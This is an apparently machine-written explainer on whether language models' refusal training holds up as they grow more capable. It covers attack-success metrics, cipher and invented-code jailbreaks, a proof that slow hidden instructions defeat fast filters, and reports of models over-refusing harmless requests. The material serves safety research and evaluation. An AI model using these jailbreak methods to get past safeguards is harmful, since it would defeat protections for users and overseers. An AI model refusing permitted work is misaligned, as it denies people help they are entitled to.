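# Adversarial robustness of safety behavior before and after capability gains

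## What is tested when a safe model becomes more capable

Companies train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Adversarial robustness is how well that training holds up when someone deliberately tries to defeat it. Each time a company makes a model more capable, it needs to know whether the model still refuses what it refused before. One way to find out is to attack the model before and after the change and compare the results.

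### How a model learns to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, they train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and audio, which gives it broad knowledge, including dangerous knowledge that nobody filtered out beforehand. In post-training, they refine it with smaller, targeted datasets. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalizes others, and it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the rewards come from human preferences.

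Safety training applies these methods to harmful requests and rewards refusal. Developers use it to produce safety behavior, which chiefly means refusing harmful requests and staying within the model's instructions. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of harmful requests and attacks, such training often leaves a model with a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

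Developers reward refusals on a finite set of examples and hope that the behavior extends to other requests, but the training does not guarantee that it will. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Many jailbreaks exploit mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover.

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model fail in order to measure or improve it. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) distinguishes red-teaming from malicious attacks because it is a controlled process, which developers typically run on their own models.

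A red team also has to decide whether to attack a model or the whole system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and other software. Such a system may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, so it can look safe even when the model wrote a harmful answer. If a developer adds a better filter along with a more capable model, the system's test results can improve while the model's own safety behavior gets worse.

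### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Take $n$ harmful requests $P_1, \dots, P_n$. An attack $\tau$ turns each request into an altered prompt $\tau(P_i)$, and the model $L$ answers it. A judge $J$, which may be a person or a program, compares the answer with the original request and returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Then

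$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\, P_i\big).$$

Suppose a red team attacks two models with the same 200 harmful requests. It gets harmful answers to 30 of them from the older model and 12 from its successor, so the rate falls from 15% to 6%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that published comparisons of this kind often fail to show that one model resists attack better than another. Two of their reasons matter a great deal for before-and-after testing.

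The measured success rate of an attack depends partly on the number of tries. A model's answers vary between attempts, and many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. If a single attempt works with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, at least one of $K$ attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.05$, the same attack on the same model has a success rate of 5% with one try and about 92% with fifty. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, an openly downloadable model from Meta. In an earlier evaluation, its rate was 31% on unaltered requests with one try each. When they repeated the same requests 50 times and counted any success, the rate was 83%, though other settings also differed.

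The other reason is the judge. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Let the true rate be 50% for both the old model and the new one. If the judge catches 76% of real successes on the old model and wrongly counts 16% of failures, the measured rate is 46%. If the figures on the new model are 90% and 30%, the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, and yet the new one appears 14 points more vulnerable.

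The choice of automated judge can determine whether a newer model appears less safe than its predecessor. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran one attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 and gave the same answers to eight automated judges. A human annotator found almost no difference in attack success rate, with 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. One judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, a difference that was not significant after statistical correction. Another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which remained significant. This second judge flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator did not count as harmful, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A developer relying on that judge would have reported a decline in safety behavior, largely because the judge mistook refusals for harm. The human figures come from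 only one annotator, so they are just a reference point. Still, the problem is hard to dismiss when 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed do not define harm.

### Kinds of capability gain

A capability gain is any change that makes a model able to do more. Five kinds recur in the research:

- Greater size. Developers pre-train a model with more weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and usually with more data and computing power.
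- Further training of an existing model, for example on computer code or medical images. This can be cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one, and notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.
- Longer reasoning. Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. Developers can then let it produce more steps, which takes more computing power at the time of use.
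- Longer context, meaning that the model can take in more text at once. More room in the prompt also leaves more room for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights.
- Replacement by a successor, which often combines several of these changes and adds new safety training.

These changes affect safety behavior in different ways. Further training alters the weights that safety training set. Letting a finished model reason for longer leaves its weights unchanged, so if refusals then weaken, the cause must be what the model does with the extra steps. A successor model is the hardest case to interpret because its developer has usually changed the abilities and the safety training at the same time.

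### Three levels of testing

The mildest tests are run under benign conditions, meaning that nobody tries to defeat the safety behavior. The plainest example is the direct request test, in which the tester asks outright for something harmful. In the formula above, $\tau$ then leaves each request unchanged. The result depends heavily on the list of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one list of 160 supposedly harmful requests, for which the original study had reported success rates between 31% and 52% without any attack. Some of the requests were for things like tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers those has not lost its safety behavior.

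A fixed attack suite is a set of known attacks that testers apply unchanged to every model, so it is easy to repeat on both the old model and the new one. In an adaptive attack, a human or automated attacker observes how the particular model behaves and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

Fixed and adaptive attacks can produce opposite results on the same target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically using fixed attacks or general-purpose ones with small budgets. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defenses. The models did not become more capable between the two measurements, so these results can't be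 used to predict how any particular successor will perform. They do show that a near-zero rate on a fixed suite can be weak evidence of robustness.

Either kind of testing may include capability-gated attacks, which work only on models with an ability that weaker ones lack. A test suite built for an older model may contain none of these attacks.

### What "before" and "after" must hold constant

To compare attack success rates before and after a capability gain, testers have to give both models the same harmful requests, allow the same number of tries, count successes in the same way, and check the judge's errors on each model separately. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of these rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Testers should also use the same filters and standing instructions with both models, or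 leave them out for both. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the length of answer the model was allowed to generate could change the measured rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had not standardized this length.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes new prompts for each model, so testers cannot keep the prompts the same. They can hold constant the attacker's skill, access to the model, time, and computing power. If the red team spends a week on the old model and an afternoon on the new one, a lower attack success rate on the new model is weak evidence that it is more robust.

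Capability also interferes with the measurement. Wan and colleagues distinguish between complying with a harmful request and producing something that could cause harm. A weak model may comply but write instructions that would never work. If the judge counts only usable harm, that model scores as safe, and its attack success rate will rise as it becomes more capable, even if it refuses just as often. A judge that counts any compliance avoids this problem but doesn't separate useless answers from dangerous ones, so testers probably need both figures.

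To learn whether a capability gain damaged safety behavior, researchers need a version of the model that differs only in the gain. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), used this kind of control, though it varied safety-related training rather than capability. The researchers started two models from the same point and gave them equal computing power for reinforcement learning, but mixed a small share of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into the training of only one. That model proved harder to steer toward harm with hostile prompts, and the extra data was the natural explanation. In another test, they trained models on bad medical advice, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. The model given the extra data again held up better, but the researchers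 acknowledge that this result cannot separate the effect of that data from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

### Does alignment keep up with capability?

An older dispute about alignment, the match between what an AI system aims at and what people want from it, underlies these practical questions. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicted that an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but that its alignment will not carry over. He called this transition the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, partly by giving them a desire for sex. Once people could reason well enough to invent contraception, they used it to satisfy that desire without reproducing.

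Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), traces the claim to a difference in feedback. A system can learn that its beliefs are false or its plans are bad when predictions fail or bridges fall down, but it gets no such feedback about bad goals. As it keeps discovering new options, it therefore gets better at pursuing whatever goals it has, and nothing corrects those goals to match what its makers intended.

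The opposite view is that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Language models also learn a good deal about human values from reading what people write. A preference can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. Millidge adds a caveat that applies directly to attacks, which is that a model trained to judge outcomes may be right nearly everywhere and still have weak spots that a strong optimizer working against it could find.

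Byrnes says the disagreement is about whether the system's good motivation is robust to begin with. If a system is firmly disposed to be helpful and harmless, that disposition can guide it in many new situations. Soares's side doubts that training produces a disposition firm enough to survive a large change in what the system knows and can do. Byrnes leans pessimistic.

Ordinary test results do little to settle this. If a more capable model refuses more direct requests, Millidge can take that as encouraging, but it is also what Soares predicted. Soares expected models to improve on measures of alignment before the transition and warned that the improvement would create "a false sense of security". He answered the objection that this makes his claim unfalsifiable by saying that he was naming in advance the results he would not count against it, such as good answers to moral questions. He conceded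 that skeptics might well stay skeptical until it was too late.

A survival criterion is a measurable condition for saying that safety behavior survived a capability gain, and it is useful only if testers set it before they see the results. For example, the criterion could be that an adaptive attack with the same budget succeeds on no larger a share of the same requests after the gain than before, allowing for chance. With 200 requests, a measured rate of 15% has an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way. Jagadeesh and colleagues measure a related property they call alignment persistence, which is how well good behavior holds up under hostile prompts and harmful further training. They measure it because a model can behave well by default and still be easy to push into behaving badly.

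If a model met this condition, Soares could still be right. His claim concerns a transition that Byrnes judged, in early 2025, had not yet begun, and Byrnes told a commenter that evidence from the models available then could not settle the question. Refusing a harmful request under pressure is also much narrower than having the right goals. But a model could fail to meet the condition, and that would show that a particular gain in capability had reduced that model's resistance.

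## Why a capability gain could weaken or strengthen resistance to attack

Most theories of how capability affects jailbreaks start from *Jailbroken*, in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried 30 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They attributed the successful attacks to two failures of safety training. Sometimes refusing conflicts with other behavior that training rewards, and sometimes the model has an ability that its safety training never covered.

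### Competing objectives

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. Wei and colleagues use the term competing objectives for cases where the first two aims conflict with the third. An attacker can write a prompt so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. To check that this conflict made such attacks work, the researchers altered two of the attacks to remove it. On 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' red-teaming, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other.

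They did not expect larger models to escape the conflict, because it comes from what the training optimizes. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built. In simplified form, its training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and it can favor refusals. The KL term measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, and the last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text $z$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight these two terms. Both terms keep the model close to what it learned before safety training, and training a larger model on the same formula involves the same trade-off between that closeness and the reward.

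This argument explains why the conflict persists, but not how often attackers will successfully exploit it. One role-play attack worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. That training also made Claude refuse a harmless request in the same role-play. The protection was narrow, since at least one of the other attacks still worked on Claude for each of the 32 requests.

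### Mismatched generalization

Mismatched generalization arises because the text used in pre-training is far more plentiful and varied than the text used in safety training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, requests in languages that are uncommon in the training data can sometimes get past a model's safeguards.

Wei and colleagues thought scale could make this failure worse. GPT-4 could follow encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, but it applied fewer safeguards to them. Wei and colleagues also expected the number of possible attacks to grow combinatorially. For example, if a model can understand requests altered in any combination of ten ways, there are $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$ combinations, and an eleventh way raises the number to 2,047. Safety training that covers each alteration only on its own would cover about 1% of the combinations in the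 first case and about 0.5% in the second.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, combined known attack techniques that have limited effect on current models when used alone. On gpt-oss-20b, an openly downloadable OpenAI model, the attack success rate rose from 14.3% for a single technique to 71.4% for the combination. This is what one would expect if safety training had covered the individual techniques but not their combination. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers used only 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the two rates correspond to success in one category and in five. They also think the combined tasks overloaded the model and left it less capacity to judge safety, and the experiment can't separate this cause from a gap in the training data. It also used only one model, so it didn't test whether the problem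 grows with capability.

A developer might hope to close the gap with more safety data. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, give a reason for doubt. They compare learning to do a task with learning to do it safely. Each amounts to learning a function $f$ from a description of the task to the right behavior, and a function is harder to learn from examples if its output changes a lot when the task changes a little. The Lipschitz constant captures this. It is the smallest $L$ for which

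$$\|f(Q_1)-f(Q_2)\| \le L\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|$$

for every pair of tasks $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The researchers studied a standard control problem in which safety means coping with the worst disturbances. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, $L$ can be arbitrarily larger for the safe behavior than for the unsafe one.

Their experiments supported this. They trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in settings that included a simulated drone and a language model doing customer-management work. The agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but imitated the safe one considerably less well on new tasks. The experiments didn't involve jailbreaks, and acting safely is a different skill from recognizing a harmful request, so Millidge's argument that judging an outcome is easier than producing it could still hold for refusals.

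### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues concluded that models probably need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself. A filter that runs on a weaker model can't flag a disguised request that it can't read, and human reviewers can have the same trouble.

In a related result, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models can't be protected by a filter that runs much faster than they do. The harmful instruction is hidden in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that conceals a message until someone has spent a set amount of computation on opening it. A powerful model can open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the faster filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, and the researchers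 admit that the model they constructed may behave in a contrived way.

The theorem concerns filters outside the model. If the model judges requests itself, it has already done the computation that the filter couldn't do, so a gain in understanding might help it refuse harmful ones.

### How capability could help a model refuse

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that relies on this possibility. The method teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. Wei and colleagues had speculated that a successor to GPT-4 might be able to follow instructions in a simple cipher that GPT-4 could not read reliably, which would give attackers a new way to attack. In an example that OpenAI published, its reasoning model o1 refuses a request in that cipher because it can decode the request and work out that it breaks the rules.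 This is one example chosen by the developer, so we can't infer how often o1 would do the same.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini against many attacks, letting the models reason for longer but giving them no additional training against the attacks. In many settings the attack success rate fell toward zero. The main exception was requests for harmful help, where the rules are often ambiguous. Attackers kept finding phrasings for which an answer did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not close these loopholes. According to the researchers, a robust model has to tell instructions apart from other material in its prompt, have rules that specify what is allowed, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the model's ability to apply the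 rules to unfamiliar cases.

Even there, the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on earlier training. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. In one experiment, they altered images to make three models produce a chosen sentence, then added an instruction to resist the attack. The instruction made the attack much harder on the model with the most training against altered images. It gave no clear benefit to the model with less of that training, and it made the model with none easier to attack. This looks like mismatched generalization again, because a model can't apply a rule to an input that it misreads.

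Longer reasoning can also reduce robustness. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that it consistently did so when the intermediate steps were accessible.

A more capable model might also be better at recognizing the purpose of a disguised request. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained three models to state the intent behind each request before answering it. All three already refused every direct request in the test. The table shows how often one automated attack succeeded with no added defense, with a plain instruction to analyze intent, and after the training.

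| Model | No added defense | Instruction only | Intent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

Yeo and colleagues think the instruction worked unevenly because the models differ in their ability to infer harmful intent. If so, a capability gain that improved this ability should make a model harder to attack. But they taught the skill directly, and models may not acquire it as their general capability improves. *REFLECTOR* (2026) reports that several reasoning models with strong scores in mathematics remained highly vulnerable to two automated attacks.

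Recognizing harm also doesn't guarantee a refusal. *SafeDepth* (2026), which concerns models that skip some of their layers to save computing power, examined the signals inside a model as it processed 200 harmful prompts. For 62 of them, the signal at layer 20 already indicated danger, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

Capability may also help during safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models gain more robustness from each training example of an attack, so the same safety data could protect a larger model better.

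### Separating understanding from compliance

For an attack with a disguised request to work, the model has to understand the request and then comply with it. Let $U$ be the probability that it understands, and $C$ the probability that it complies once it has understood. The probability of a successful attack is then

$$S = U \times C.$$

In an invented example, an older model understands 5% of disguised requests of a certain kind and complies with 80% of those. Its successor understands 90% and complies with 30% of those.

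| | Understands | Complies once it understands | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Successor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

The attack succeeds almost seven times as often on the successor, even though the successor refuses 70% of the requests it understands and the older model refuses only 20%. The older model's 4% attack success rate is not evidence of good safety behavior, because the model would have complied with most of these requests if it had been able to read them.

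Whether safety behavior survived this capability gain depends on how survival is measured. An attacker gets more harmful answers than before, so the successor fails a criterion based on attack success. However, safety training now works better on the requests that reach it. A developer who sees only the rise from 4% to 27% might look for damage to the refusal training, when the real problem is that the training hasn't kept pace with a new ability.

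Data from Wei and colleagues allow a rough check. They sorted answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones, and the unclear group included cases where the model did not understand the request. With one encoded attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91% of the requests and harmful answers to 3%. For GPT-4 the figures were zero and 34%. If we count the unclear answers as failures to understand, both models complied with about a third of the requests they understood, and greater understanding accounts for nearly all of the rise in harmful answers. However, the estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo could easily be far off, because it rests on the three requests out of 32 that did not get unclear answers.

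A better way to estimate $U$ is to disguise harmless requests in the same way and see whether the model can answer them. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) used this method to study how jailbreaks affect model ability, and also ran disguised harmful requests on a model that doesn't refuse them. Dividing the attack success rate by the estimated $U$ gives an estimate of $C$. The method is imperfect because a model may refuse a strange-looking prompt without having understood it.

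Howe and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by scoring attacks only on items that the model handled correctly before the attack. They point out that otherwise nobody can tell whether a later mistake comes from a lack of robustness or a lack of ability. This filter covers only the original requests, so with a capability-gated attack, testers would still have to check that the model can read the altered version.

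When a judge counts only usable harm, the quality of the answer is a third factor. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the Anthropic models they tested, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort, partly because the stronger models could decode disguises that Haiku could not. Developers therefore can't count on a jailbreak to make a model's answers useless.

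### What attack success should look like as capability grows

The mechanisms above predict different curves. The table shows invented figures for four models, from the least to the most capable.

| Pattern | Understanding | Compliance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.01, 0.02, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.4 for all | 0.00, 0.01, 0.38, 0.39 |
| Rise, then fall | 0.05, 0.5, 0.9, 0.98 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.04, 0.30, 0.27, 0.10 |
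| Steady decline | 1 for all | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

If mismatched generalization were the only factor, an attack would fail until models acquired the ability it depends on, and then work on every later model, because safety training would never extend to that ability.

If refusals improve while understanding grows, attack success can rise and then fall. With capability $x$, the relative change in attack success is

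$$\frac{S'(x)}{S(x)} = \frac{U'(x)}{U(x)} + \frac{C'(x)}{C(x)}.$$

Attack success rises as long as understanding grows by a larger proportion than compliance shrinks. Understanding can't exceed 1, so its growth must eventually slow, and any further improvement in refusals then lowers success. Zaremba and colleagues saw something like this when they gave a model more time to reason. In some settings attack success rose at first, which they link to earlier evidence that a model may need a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's intent. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) found a similar peak by varying the difficulty of a code rather than the model's capability. Models gave incoherent answers when the code was too hard and refused when it was too easy.

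Evidence that attack success peaks at an intermediate model size is weaker. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), the success rate of prompt injections on Qwen 2.5 models rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. The test had only 480 prompts, so the drop could be due to chance, and the researchers had compressed the larger model to fit their hardware.

Attack success should decline steadily with capability when even the weakest model understands the attack, as with persuasion in plain language. Added capability then affects only whether the model complies. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models to imitate human red-teamers. Across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, attack success usually fell along an S-shaped curve as the target became more capable than the attacker.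 If competing objectives were the only mechanism, and scale did nothing to ease the conflict between them, the curve would be flat.

Testers often can't distinguish these patterns by comparing only two models. A rise from one model to the next could be a threshold or the first half of a peak, and a fall could be a steady decline or the second half of a peak. Testers need a third model, or separate estimates of understanding and compliance.

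From one model to the next, some attacks can also become less effective while others become more effective. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the success rate of the role-play attack fell from 97% to 75%, while a complex attack that did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 94% on GPT-4. The average success rate over a fixed set of attacks can therefore fall even as a new attack becomes highly effective. An attacker free to choose will use whichever attack works best. When Wei and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of their attacks succeeded, the rate was 100% for both models.

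## Experiments with coded requests that weaker models cannot read

A harmful request written in code can work only on a model that can read the code, and even that model may refuse. This makes coded requests a simple example of a capability-gated attack, and researchers have tried them on models released from 2023 to 2026.

### Why a readable code can get past safety training

Coded requests are a clear case of mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues think that large models learn common encodings during pre-training, while safety training probably includes few or no requests in such an unnatural form. This remains a hypothesis because outsiders can't inspect commercial models' training data.

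A model also has to be able to read a request before it can recognize it as harmful. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal signals whether an exchange is harmful. The researchers trained the probe on plain text and then applied it to text in five codes. Their score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful exchange above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. On Llama 3.1 8B, which couldn't read the codes, the probe scored about 60%. After they trained the model to read the codes, the same probe scored 98.85%, close to its 99.90% on plain text. The internal signal that a request is harmful therefore seems to develop along with the ability to read it, though a model can have that signal and still answer the request.

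Encoding a request may affect only whether the model refuses, not how it produces a harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed the weights they had linked to harmful output. Qwen 2.5 14B then gave clearly harmful answers to 2.0% of requests in one common encoding, down from 20.9%. The researchers left Llama 3.1 8B out of this test because it couldn't decode the requests.

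### From common encodings to invented ones

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested models with harmful requests written in a standard data encoding. GPT-4 could follow these requests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a harmless request encoded the same way, which suggests that it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 had only partly learned another code, a simple cipher. It gave harmful answers to 16% of the requests in that cipher, refused 22%, and gave unclear answers to the other 62%. OpenAI later published an example in which its o1 model decoded a request in the same cipher and refused it.

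Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 11 kinds of unsafe content. With the most effective English code, on average 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 72.1% of GPT-4's were unsafe. With the most effective Chinese code, the figures were 17.4% and 45.2%.

For requests about crime, human annotators also checked whether the answers were natural and relevant. With three of the four English codes, none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were, compared with 24%, 86% and 94% of GPT-4's. With the fourth, 48% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were natural and relevant, as were all of GPT-4's. In that code, 37.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were unsafe, compared with 68.3% of GPT-4's. If a relevant answer means the model understood the request, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with about 78% of the requests it understood and GPT-4 with about 68%. On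 this estimate, GPT-4 was no more likely to comply with requests it understood, and its better understanding of the code accounts for the whole increase in unsafe answers. The annotators checked only 50 answers per code, so the true rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo could be as low as 60%.

The main reported gap between the two models reflects both the ability to read a code and a tendency to imitate examples. The prompts contained examples of unsafe answers, and when Yuan and colleagues replaced these with harmless ones, GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers on the fourth code fell from 68.3% to 2.0%. The rate fell less on two other codes, from 73.4% to 25.6% and from 55.3% to 39.7%. GPT-4 also gave unsafe answers 70.9% of the time to a control version that kept the framing of the attack but used no real code.

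Even in 2023, a model that could read a code did not always give harmful answers. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave relevant answers to 96% of the crime requests written in the fourth code, and none of its answers was unsafe.

These attacks all relied on codes that had probably appeared in the models' pre-training data. Yuan and colleagues also invented a code, but it failed even when they gave the models more than ten examples. A year later, *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) reported success rates of up to 40% on GPT-4o with invented codes. GPT-4o was also most over-defensive (too quick to refuse) on the codes it decoded best.

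*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, October 2024) used randomly generated codes that the target model learned from the prompt. The attack therefore depended on a general ability to learn codes, not on knowledge of any particular one. The table shows the results on the 320 requests of the HarmBench test set and compares them with the combined results of 11 earlier coded attacks, where a request counted as broken if any of the 11 worked.

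| Model | Random codes | Any of 11 earlier attacks | Tries with random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 39.7% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 27.8% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20.9% | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 15.3% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 28.1% | 40 |

On a smaller set of 50 requests, the random codes succeeded on 66% to 94%, depending on the model. People checked every answer that the automated judge had marked as harmful, so false positives are less of a concern than in many studies. The number of tries is a bigger concern, because repeated tries more than doubled the single-try success rate on every model, and the earlier attacks had only 11 tries between them. All five models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

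### Why success rises and then falls with difficulty

Huang, Li and Tang could make their codes easier or harder. They sorted the unsuccessful answers from two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, into three types:

- Refusal, in which the model gave a standard apology and declined.
- Unhelpfulness, in which it gave a short, empty answer, often repeating the request and offering general help.
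- Incoherence, in which it produced jumbled text or repeated the same words over and over.

As the codes became harder, the model went from refusing requests to giving incoherent and unhelpful answers. Attacks worked best with codes of intermediate difficulty, where the model could still follow the request but no longer refused it reliably.

A simple formula shows why a more capable model would have its peak at a harder code. Let $d$ be the difficulty of the code. Suppose that a model understands the request with probability $e^{-d/a}$ and, if it understands, refuses with probability $e^{-d/b}$. Then $a$ measures how far its reading ability extends into hard codes, and $b$ how far its refusals do. The probability that the attack succeeds is

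$$S(d) = e^{-d/a}\left(1 - e^{-d/b}\right),$$

which is highest at

$$d^* = b\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the attack success rate peaks at 25%, at a difficulty of 0.69. If a capability gain triples $a$ and leaves $b$ alone, the peak rises to 47%, at a difficulty of 1.39. If safety training triples $b$ as well, the peak returns to 25%, at a difficulty of 2.08. The peak rate depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$, so better reading makes the most effective code more successful only when refusals don't improve in proportion. The formula is only an illustration, but it captures what Wei and colleagues meant by safety-capability parity.

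Huang, Li and Tang report the same pattern. To estimate how much ability each model kept in each code, they measured how well it answered exam questions in that code, then compared this with attack success. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, attack success peaked higher for the more capable model, which also kept more of its ability at that peak. Google's Gemini models were an exception, because attack success on them kept rising as the codes became easier.

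This evidence suggests a link with capability, but it is weak. The comparison used only 35 harmful requests, so a measured rate near 50% could be off by about 16 points either way. In the full HarmBench test, attacks succeeded slightly less often against GPT-4o than against GPT-4o mini, despite more tries. The researchers searched most thoroughly for effective codes on the cheaper models, so the codes used against GPT-4o may have been poorly suited to it.

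Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Three Minds, One Legend* by attacking Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the model resisted the simplest codes better but was more vulnerable to all the harder ones. The peak attack success rate rose above 65% and occurred at a harder code. This fits other evidence that reasoning helps models read codes. In *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of decoding problems, reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models, although even advanced models scored only about 45.

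Researchers disagree about why models refuse less often as codes get harder. Mismatched generalization would explain it if harder codes look less and less like the safety training data. Huang, Li and Tang prefer an explanation they call computational overload. The model has to decode the request, work out an answer and judge whether the request is safe, and difficult decoding leaves too little capacity for the judgment.

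One of their results counts somewhat against overload. They added a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that only checked the conversation for harm. Although it didn't have to compose an answer, it lowered the success rate by only about 10 points, from 73.8%. The checker still had to decode the text while judging it, so overload remains possible. If overload is the main cause, adding coded examples to the safety training may not be enough to restore refusals.

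### What newer models do with codes they can read

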